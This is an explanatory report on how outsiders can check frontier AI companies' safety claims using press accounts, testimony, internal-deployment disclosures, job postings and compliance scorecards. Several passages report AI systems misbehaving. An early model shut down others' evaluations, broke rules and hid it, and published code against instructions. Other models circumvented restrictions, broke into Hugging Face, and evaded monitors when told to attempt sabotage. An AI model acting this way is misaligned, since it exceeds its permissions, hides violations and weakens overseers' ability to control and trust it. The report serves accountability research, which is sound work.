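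Staff sometimes speak to reporters anonymously. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported on the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o model and quoted one person as saying, "We basically failed at the process," which Futurism used as a headline. In the same report, which the Sun Journal republished, an OpenAI representative agreed that the timing was tight but said he had raised this with company leaders in April. He said they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. He added that the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

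The two accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. According to both, OpenAI tested the model in a hurry, and the representative's admission carries some weight because it was against the company's interest. They differ on whether the tests were good enough, a judgement outsiders cannot make from either quotation. Critics judge the episode against the White House commitments, but those set no minimum length for a round of testing. The remarks are evidence of a poor process, but they do not show that OpenAI broke a promise.

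Lawsuits can produce answers that reporters cannot get. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

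Murati heard the remark herself and testified under oath, so she is a strong witness to what Altman said. She now runs a rival AI company, which is a reason for some caution, but she would have risked a perjury charge by inventing the conversation. Records from the legal team would be better evidence of what the lawyers had decided than her belief is. Her answer also doesn't establish that the model was released without review. If she doubted Altman at the time, she may have made sure that the board saw it.

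## Company disclosures about models used internally

Murati's account became public only because of a lawsuit. Internal deployment is the hardest kind to check because outsiders usually learn what a company does with an unreleased model when the company decides to tell them. An unreleased model has no launch date to compare with a system card and no customers to complain on a support forum, as Gupta did about Sydney. Its users work for the company and usually have to keep quiet about it.

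Companies often have no duty to tell the public about a model while they are using it only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text. Both require large developers to publish their general approach to risks from internal use. Developers must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but these reports go to regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the Californian law nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what companies should make public about internal deployments. A company can therefore obey the law without the public knowing anything about its best model.

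Outsiders learn about internal use from system cards that mention use before release, research posts, incident reports and occasional leaks. For example, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed about six months of internal use and safety testing before launch. Delaney and colleagues think such periods have become shorter, and cite three weeks of testing by contractors for GPT-5. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is weak evidence, because METR had access to the model for three weeks but OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

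### Claude Mythos Preview

In an unplanned disclosure on 26 March 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible because its publishing software made uploads public by default. One file was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, which it described as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed".

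A draft is weaker evidence than a published announcement, since it may contain plans that the company later drops. This draft used two names, Mythos and Capybara, apparently for the same model. Anthropic's reply to Fortune was more useful because a spokesperson acknowledged that the company had trained the model and said that a small group of "early access customers" was testing it. Neither the draft nor the reply revealed when Anthropic's own staff had started using it.

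On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It also disclosed that an early version had become available for internal use on 24 February (*System Card*, 2026). Staff had therefore had access to the model for 30 days when the leak exposed it, and for six weeks when Anthropic announced it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also took effect on 24 February. It already gave Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after determining that the model was risky enough to require one. If Anthropic determined this on the first day of internal use, the analysis was due on 26 March and the system card was 12 days late. If it did so on 8 March or later, the card was on time. Anthropic may instead have decided that the clause did not apply.

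Anthropic does not mention such a determination in the card's account of its release decision, and the other evidence is mixed. The company was worried enough about the model to hold it back for a 24-hour safety review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before. But it wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions. The clause covers risks from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks, so the cyber abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos from the public could not have started the 30-day period by themselves. There is no good evidence of a breach, but outsiders cannot rule one out without the date of the determination.

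The most capable model in the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February was the older Claude Opus 4.6. The shared date of 24 February may therefore look suspicious, but Anthropic could have waited another day before giving staff access to Mythos if it had wanted an excuse to leave the model out of the report.

In the card, Anthropic also acknowledged that the 24-hour review had missed the model's most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. For the review, a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. Staff then saw "a few dozen significant incidents", nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down everyone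 else's similar evaluations. In rare cases, the model broke a rule and tried to hide it.

This admission is quite credible because it makes Anthropic's new procedure look inadequate, and the company could easily have left it out. But Anthropic made the admission only after adjusting the model's training, when it could add that the final version behaved much better.

### OpenAI's long-running model

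In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Outsiders therefore knew the company had a very capable unreleased model. They learned only on 20 July, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that the model had caused problems inside the company.

OpenAI designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models would have given up, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that examines whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

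OpenAI wrote that it had restored access "several weeks ago", so the public learned of the pause only after it had ended. The post does not give the dates of the pause or the number of staff who had access. The details it does give are probably accurate, since OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures. But OpenAI did have a reason to publish an episode that ended well, because it supports the company's argument for "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases a model gradually and learns from the problems.

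One of the incidents left public evidence. OpenAI staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it submitted them to the public GitHub page of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos similarly published a staff member's code on GitHub against that person's wishes.

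Internal models can leave evidence that outsiders could find but would have difficulty recognising. A contestant might notice an unusually good entry from an OpenAI account without knowing whether a person or an unreleased model wrote it. Such entries are worth saving because the company may later explain them.

### The Critical threshold and the break-in at Hugging Face

In its July post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model. Days later, it disclosed that two models it was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Both statements can be true, because the July statement concerned staff use of one model and the break-in happened during testing. An investigator should ask whether the unreleased model was the one described in the post.

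Critics were more interested in whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) collected their arguments in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the internally deployed model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. The founder of the Midas Project agreed that this was the plain reading, since the system had worked independently over a weekend and tried several ways to get in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

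Their inference is reasonable but incomplete. To reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws, a model must be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder conceded that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. An attack on one company also doesn't prove that a model could attack many. The break-in looks closer to the other route to Critical, a novel attack carried out from start to finish, but that would require evidence that Hugging Face was a hardened target and that the strategy was new.

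OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review. The company may not have finished its assessment, so its failure to answer was not an admission. Its later posts partly answered the questions. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed Sol as High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not given that rating to the unreleased model in the break-in. It did not explain in either post why that model was not rated Critical.

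The break-in also weakened OpenAI's position in its earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which it had argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's founder told Nolan that it would be hard to say the same of models that had reportedly operated by themselves for days.

### Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Over the next four weeks, it published several updates on which work it had stopped and which it had allowed to continue.

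| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's statement | On hold | Going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Internal Astra work that does not meet new security controls | Astra work that meets them |
| 18 August | It has slowed development to strengthen its safeguards | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, and many Astra workloads | Some Astra training and evaluations |
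| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Some smaller experimental training runs | The large run, restarted on 28 August |
| 3 September | It is releasing GPT-6 Astra | No new information | Public use |

In the August update, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had already paused internal use of its long-running model, so the description is accurate only if internal use doesn't count as part of development.

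The two-week pause was probably not a response to the finding about Astra. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had apparently begun by 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. In September, OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. The Astra work that OpenAI stopped from 7 August onward is therefore better evidence of a response to the Critical threshold.

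#### Whether OpenAI halted development

In 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The interpretation of this promise matters because some Astra training continued throughout August.

On the reading that favours OpenAI, the company kept its promise and perhaps did more than it had to. The requirement to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that it could not rule this out for Astra. It still published a list of stricter controls that day and stopped the Astra work that did not meet them. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards, even if they are not all in place, and it had described them by the time it designated Astra on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as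 a requirement of the framework.

Critics can answer that halting development means stopping all of it, which OpenAI never claimed to have done. They can also argue that OpenAI should have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August, because it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could not rule out that level. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, so it may still have been working out the standard while some Astra training went ahead.

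The favourable reading fits the framework's wording slightly better, mainly because of the word "specified". But if that reading is right, the promise is much weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the standard itself and can end a halt on the day it begins by publishing a list of controls. The most useful missing fact is when OpenAI finished specifying its Critical safeguards.

Others doubted that the slowdown was large enough to matter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that companies had settled on the milder word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic held that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI says the new security work caused great cost and delay, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Outsiders cannot easily measure that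 delay because they do not know when the run would otherwise have started.

On release day, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, much like Anthropic's review of Mythos. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Companies rely heavily on monitoring to show that internal deployments are safe. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions when not told to attempt sabotage.

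### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

A questionnaire can reveal facts that a company would leave out of a launch post. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks developers about internal deployment for a regular index that grades their safety practices. For the *AI Safety Index* (2025), it asked whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment", which it defined as many teams having access for normal use. Access for a few teams testing or developing a model does not count.

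When a survey asked about each company's most capable public model, OpenAI said that outside tests of its model, GPT-5, finished after broad internal deployment. It gave the same answer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In the first survey, one other company said its outside tests came before broad internal deployment, and another said it had completed only the outside tests on cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness by then.

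OpenAI's answer is credible because the company gained nothing by choosing the least flattering option. It shows that outsiders' findings came too late to affect the decision to give many teams access to the model. It does not show that OpenAI broke the promises it made at Seoul, because those leave the use of outside testers to its judgement, and it could have run its own tests before giving staff the model.

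The institute also asked what safety testing companies require before broad internal deployment. In late 2025, answers ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had replaced version 2 of the framework. OpenAI had made a forecast rather than a promise, but anyone who relied on it would have expected clearer rules by the time they were needed.

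In the same answer, OpenAI said models "forecasted to reach Critical" would also need additional safeguards during development. That gives some support to critics who think OpenAI's duties began before the official designation, though OpenAI was writing about safeguards, not a halt.

By summer 2026, OpenAI had a monitoring system that, according to its survey answer, ran on "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and reviewed whole conversations. On 18 August, OpenAI explained that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. With the qualifier "standard", the survey answer may have been entirely accurate, but a reader could easily have thought that the monitoring also covered models under test.

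In both surveys, the institute asked companies to choose from a list of specific safeguards for internal use, such as keeping logs for 30 days. OpenAI referred to its previous answer both times. The institute can publish such answers but cannot make a company choose an option, and it has no access to the systems the company describes.

### Proposals for reporting on internal use

Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose four kinds of information about models used internally for important work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's systems: what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. They also include public models that do such work, because a model's release does not make its internal use any safer. Some of their questions would be easy to check for changes from one report to the next:

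- What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to these models?
- Do they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Roughly how many employees have access?

Companies have some good reasons to keep information about their internal models private. Details of computing use could reveal research plans to competitors, and a description of the safeguards could help somebody evade them. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This deals with most of the objections, but they concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, and that risk gives companies with poor practices the strongest reason to resist.

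Delaney and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. The company would have to assess the means, motive and opportunity for harmful acts by the model itself and by employees. For a model, means include its skill at research and hacking, motive includes any record of misbehaviour, and opportunity depends on its permissions and on who is monitoring it. The company would give the part about employees to regulators in confidence, so that malicious insiders could not use it as a guide.

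Under this proposal, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos in late February instead of April. That report would have come out before staff discovered the worst behaviour, so it might have been more reassuring than the eventual system card. Early reports would therefore need updates. A simpler improvement would be for companies to announce when broad internal use of a new model begins, even if the full analysis takes longer. This would reveal something to competitors, but it would let outsiders check whether companies meet deadlines like Anthropic's.

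Both proposals rely on the company to describe itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside researchers access to their most capable internal models and to private information about their use. Each company could withdraw without the public being told until it approved private information for publication, so readers of such a report cannot be sure that no company withdrew.

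### When the evidence arrives

Most of this evidence came out after internal deployment. The public learned of Mythos 30 days after staff got access to it, and only because of a mistake. OpenAI described the problems with its long-running model after it had fixed them and restored access, and it announced the restart of its large training run four days after it happened. It warned about Astra much sooner, within a day of reaching its conclusion and 27 days before the release, but staff were already working with the model by then.

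Companies also choose which episodes to describe, and they have more reason to disclose a problem if they paused and fixed it than if they carried on regardless. The published cases may therefore make internal deployment look better managed than it is. Silence from other companies is weak evidence either way, because few of them routinely publish anything on the subject.

One company's disclosure can lead to another's. Axios reported that after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations. An investigator who reads about an incident at one company should ask its competitors the same questions and request the dates.

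## Job postings

Companies that say little about their unreleased models still have to tell job applicants what the work involves. A posting can therefore give outsiders early notice of a product the company is planning, a customer it hopes to win, a technical ability it wants to build or a safety function it is staffing. Postings are weaker evidence of what a company already does, because they describe work for someone who hasn't started yet.

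### Counting open roles

An analyst can see where a company is heading by saving every open role on its careers page on one day, sorting the roles by function and working out each function's share of the total. Repeating the count later with the same categories shows what has changed. The analyst should also save the full text of each posting, since companies take postings down. OpenAI listed 781 jobs in early September 2026, so sorting them takes a long time without software.

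In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They compared some job categories' shares of the openings with those of a year earlier. The "go-to-market" category covers sales and related work, including engineers who help customers adopt AI.

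| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 31%, up from 17% | 28%, up from 18% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market) | 11%, up from 5% | 17%, up from 11% |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 openings for work on custom chips made up 3% of its list, which implies roughly 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research. The small share of research roles in the table doesn't show that OpenAI had little interest in research. A company can double its research hiring while research's share of openings falls, if it triples its hiring in sales.

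OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten openings for jobs selling to government. One of OpenAI's and two of Anthropic's specifically concerned national security. The companies wanted these customers but may not yet have had them. Someone checking safety claims can use such postings mainly as a reason to ask which safeguards would apply to a military or intelligence customer.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings don't show a company's current staff or how many people it will hire. Twenty openings could be for a large, growing team or for one that doesn't exist yet, and a single listing may lead to ten hires or none. A rising count can mean that a company is struggling to hire. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives figures from the data company Revelio Labs on postings for jobs countering spies and leakers. These rose from 14 in 2025 to 33 in 2026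 at Anthropic, and from 9 to 22 at OpenAI. The article also quotes a former US Secret Service agent saying the two companies still couldn't find enough people.

A developer with no postings for a type of work may still have people doing it. Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's own sales staff sell its models. Senior jobs may never be advertised. Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise (2023), in *Assessing China's AI Workforce*, sorted 58,229 Chinese postings by keyword and employer, and cautioned that companies may fill senior positions through referrals, recruiters and personal networks. A company might hire the head of a safety team that way.

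Safety work is particularly hard to count, and Denain and Hutcheson give no share for it. OpenAI lists one job on its Safety Systems team under Marketing, so sorting by department would misclassify it. Searching for the word "safety" would count too many jobs, because OpenAI uses the word in the standard company description it attaches to postings for all kinds of work.

### Technical detail in single postings

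Some postings are informative individually. In March 2026, OpenAI had 15 openings for work on a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for a battery-powered portable product, another was for an engineer to run AI models directly on the device, and a third mentioned custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was planning a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. This is a good inference, but the company could still change or cancel the product.

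Working out what a company does now from its job postings takes more care with the wording. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found a ByteDance role that involved using software made for Nvidia chips to speed up the company's main system for running language models. They called this a "smoking gun" that ByteDance still used Nvidia chips to run language models. Another ByteDance posting preferred applicants who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon, and Wu, Denain and Ho took this to mean only that the company was looking into alternatives. The distinction is sensible, because a system must already exist for someone to speed it up, but a company may prefer a skill for a project that never happens. Neither posting shows how many chips of each kind ByteDance had.

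In its posting *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, OpenAI asks for someone to find cases where models act with growing independence or work around obstacles, and to "identify gaps in existing safeguards". The posting is good evidence that OpenAI considers such behaviour possible and wants to catch it. It is not an admission of any particular gap, because looking for gaps is a normal part of an investigator's job.

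### The weapons experts

In March 2026, Anthropic advertised on LinkedIn for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The job title soon spread on X. According to *Anthropic wants to hire a weapons expert. Its not what you think* (2026), some readers thought it was a joke, and others were reminded of the company in the *Terminator* films that accidentally invents a murderous AI.

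The full text of Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) describes a job in preventing misuse. The manager would test what information the models can provide about such weapons, review users' traffic for violations, help build detection tools and respond quickly to dangerous queries. Applicants needed experience in weapons defence. The manager would also create "threat models", which are accounts of how an attacker might proceed that a company needs to decide what to block. This duty sounds the most alarming out of context because the threat models cover synthesis routes and weaponisation.

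Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) describes a similar opening at OpenAI, for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic had 32 openings for specialists in preventing misuse, including one for radiological and nuclear harms. A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm to help recruit the right people. This is plausible, since a chemist who has spent years on nerve agents might overlook an advertisement for a "trust and safety specialist".

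The postings modestly support both companies' promises, made in their policies, to test for dangerous knowledge of this kind, though they are not evidence that the tests were any good. OpenAI's posting is slightly better evidence that testing was already under way. OpenAI wanted the researcher to keep "existing evals" from going stale and to supply material for system cards. Anthropic wanted its manager to "design and implement" tests, which could mean that it was improving its tests or that it was starting from nothing.

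### Safety writers and "sensitive deployments"

A month after the break-in at Hugging Face, Marketing Brew reported that OpenAI was hiring people to communicate its safety work. One of them would write retrospectives on the impact of that work without creating "unnecessary additional reporting burdens". This phrase is most naturally read as meaning extra paperwork for colleagues, because in the full text of the posting, *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations*, the person is to base the retrospectives on existing reports and investigations. Without that context, and so soon after an accident, the phrase sounds as though OpenAI wanted less reporting.

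Marketing Brew also quoted a second posting as if it were the same one. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, the job listed under Marketing, matters more to anyone who relies on system cards. The editor would oversee each card's narrative from start to publication, "exercising judgment about which details matter", and would work with lawyers and product marketing staff as well as researchers. OpenAI also asks the editor to explain what remains uncertain.

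OpenAI may therefore have run a test that is missing from a system card, and somebody may have decided to leave it out. Investigators should ask about a missing test before concluding that OpenAI never ran it. The posting is not evidence that OpenAI hides bad results, because long technical documents need editors. A good editor might have caught the passage in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that OpenAI seems to have reused from an older product's card.

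OpenAI's *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments* describes a job planning protections against misuse where mistakes would be especially serious. Its examples include government work, healthcare and customers with "zero data retention", whose conversations OpenAI does not keep. Without those records, misuse is harder to investigate afterwards. The manager would be responsible for "readiness criteria", define how to measure the remaining risk and create "launch and deployment playbooks".

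A critic could take this to mean that OpenAI was already serving such customers without criteria or playbooks. The timing offers some support for that reading. Cyber Daily reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had accepted a deal to put its AI into US Defense Department tools, and an archive, refresh.cv's *OpenAI open jobs*, dates the vacancy 17 May. But the archive gives neighbouring jobs the same date, so it is probably the day somebody copied the page, and OpenAI may have posted the job earlier. The manager might also be replacing or extending existing playbooks. OpenAI claimed that its defence agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. The posting doesn't contradict that claim, but it is a reason to ask OpenAI which readiness criteria its government deployments had to meet before it made this hire.

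### A promise that needs staff

Some safeguards work only if people are there to run them. Suppose Ostrel, the hypothetical developer, promises in its safety policy that a human will review every conversation flagged for biological misuse within an hour, day or night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people allowing for holidays. Months after the promise took effect, an analyst finds that Ostrel is advertising for three reviewers.

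An advertisement for reviewers is only weak evidence that a company lacks a working review team. To use invented figures, perhaps 70% of companies without a working team would be advertising for reviewers at any given time, but so would 50% of companies with one, because staff leave and teams grow. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, which raises a 10% probability that the safeguard is missing to only about 13%. The advertisement's wording could be much stronger evidence. Suppose Ostrel invites applicants to "build our first round-the-clock review team", a phrase that might appear in 40% of advertisements from companies without a working team and 4% of those from companies with one. The phrase has a likelihood ratio of 10 and, combined with the advertisement itself, would raise the probability to about 61%.

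Finding no vacancies would be weak evidence in Ostrel's favour. On the same figures, 30% of companies without a working team and 50% of those with one would have no advertisement. This ratio of 0.6 lowers the probability that Ostrel has no working team from 10% to about 6%. Ostrel may not be advertising because its team is full, it uses contractors or it has moved people from other departments, but it may also have forgotten the promise. The analyst would do better to ask Ostrel when reviewers first covered a night shift.

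The wording of real postings is rarely as clear as "our first". In its posting for *Program Manager, Safety*, OpenAI wrote that it was "in need of" someone to "streamline our safety review process" and called the role critical for safe deployment. The review process evidently existed, but outsiders can't tell whether it was short of staff or just growing.

OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness shows how much an investigator has to find out beyond what is in a job posting. OpenAI wrote in the listing, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, that the new head would lead the "technical strategy and execution" of its Preparedness Framework. Sam Altman publicised the vacancy on 27 December 2025. The previous head, Aleksander Madry, had moved to other work in July 2024. Of the two executives who took over, Lilian Weng left within months and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela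 moved on in 2025.

Engadget dates Quiñonero Candela's move to July, but *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* appeared in April, the month OpenAI published version 2 of the framework. He may have given up the role in April and announced his next job in July. The role may therefore have had no permanent holder for five or eight months before Altman advertised it, though someone may have been filling in.

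The vacancy did not breach the framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group assesses models and the company's leadership makes the decisions. Some of the work continued. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported that OpenAI was training models to refuse harmful cyber requests and refining its monitoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that the company had filled the post. OpenAI did so in February 2026, at about the time it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

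OpenAI therefore presumably did much of the preparation for its first High cybersecurity model without a permanent head of preparedness. It is fair to criticize the company's priorities for this. The vacancy might also help explain why OpenAI noticed so late that its rule on internal safeguards was ambiguous, though nobody has shown a connection.

Long-running listings are also hard to interpret. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a small job-tracking site, showed that a listing for a safety training researcher had been open for 3.2 years and one for an alignment researcher for two years. OpenAI may have failed to fill these jobs, or it may have hired several people through each listing. A data engineering listing had been open for 2.9 years, so long-running listings are not limited to safety roles.

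### Tesla's remote operators

No public case appears to exist in which a job posting alone exposed an AI laboratory's undisclosed deployment. The nearest well-documented example involved a plan at Tesla rather than a deployment. In November 2024, before it had a robotaxi service, Tesla advertised for engineers to build a system for operating its robotaxis and humanoid robots from a distance. "We need the ability to access and control them remotely," the company wrote, quoted in Gizmodo's *Tesla is looking to hire a team*. Popular Science's *Tesla seeks human ‘remote operators’ to help ‘autonomous’ robotaxi service* contrasted this with Tesla's marketing of the cars as self-driving.

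The advertisement was good evidence that Tesla wanted its staff to be able to drive the cars remotely. It could not show that they ever did, since the service did not yet exist. Tesla confirmed the ability 16 months later, after Senator Edward Markey had questioned seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office, reports that Tesla wrote in March 2026 that remote staff could take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla's letter called this a last resort for "rare cases", according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*.

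The journalists who read Tesla's 2024 advertisement as a sign of human backup were right. But the advertisement was only for people to build the system, so readers could not tell from it whether operators would drive the cars every day or almost never. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to tell him.

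## Scorecards built from public documents

Senator Markey put the same question to seven companies, which made their responses easy to compare. Researchers who build scorecards make similar comparisons, but mainly from documents the companies have already published. A scorecard can cover many companies and promises at once, but it combines many small judgements into one number or letter, which readers may mistake for a count of broken promises.

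### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and wrote a rule for scoring each indicator yes (1) or no (0). They then gathered what 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, partly by hand and partly with a script that queried an AI search service about each indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores, and gave a source and a quotation for each.

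For example, one indicator covers the White House text's commitment to internal red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". Under the researchers' rule, a company must distinguish its internal red-teaming from any that outsiders do, and the internal work must cover at least those three areas. OpenAI scored 1 because the system card for its o1 model documents internal red-teaming in all three. Apple scored 0 because its technical report describes manual and automatic red-teaming without naming the risks. Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises but also scored 0, because the researchers found no evidence that these covered the three areas.

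The rule is reasonable, but a company could do everything it promised and still fail by describing the work too briefly.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, which the researchers call substantial agreement. However, two people scoring at random, with about as many ones as the final results contain, would agree about half the time, so 76% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 scores through discussion and refined the rules as disagreements came up. Refining the rules probably made the scores more consistent, but it means the team decided some rules after seeing what companies had published.

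The scoring is still somewhat inconsistent. A short section at the end of a technical report earned Google the point for reporting its model's limitations. OpenAI did not get the point because its system card described several safety challenges but did not cover the model's limitations comprehensively.

Letting companies respond is a useful last step, since they may know of a page the scorers missed. Wang and colleagues describe no such stage. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard run by university researchers, has had one from the start. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the team sent companies their initial scores to dispute in 2023. In 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The average score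 rose from 37 to 58 in seven months, and much of the increase came from companies publishing more about what they were already doing.

### The White House scores

The average company scored 53% on the White House commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined that September. Wang and colleagues doubt that a lack of time explains the later group's lower score, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish.

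Security of model weights had the lowest average, which is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in the detailed results. The difference matches the three points that Palantir, a data analysis company, received by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Those points raise Palantir's score on protecting weights from zero to perfect. Readers can find such problems because the researchers published all 480 scores and the reasons for them.

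Default points matter even more for the commitment on watermarks, which help people identify AI-generated images and audio. Eight companies received all four points for this commitment because their main models produced neither. A company that produced no images or audio and had published nothing would have tied with Apple, which earned four points in total.

The order at the top also depends on what the researchers chose to count. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one point, but it earned two points, and Anthropic none, under the commitment to address society's greatest challenges. OpenAI's points were for helping cancer patients get treatment sooner and for offering AI courses to teachers. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead by 24 points to 23. Weighting also affects the order, with Google ahead of Microsoft if every indicator counts equally but behind if every commitment does.

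### What a zero or a one means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may not have done what it promised, or it may have done it without saying so. Other companies' scores on the same indicator give some idea of which is more likely. Anthropic was the only company that published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats to its models, so a zero there is almost no evidence that a company lacks one. Twelve of the 16 companies had public evidence of AI safety research, which companies like to publicise, so a zero on that indicator is better evidence that a company does little of it.

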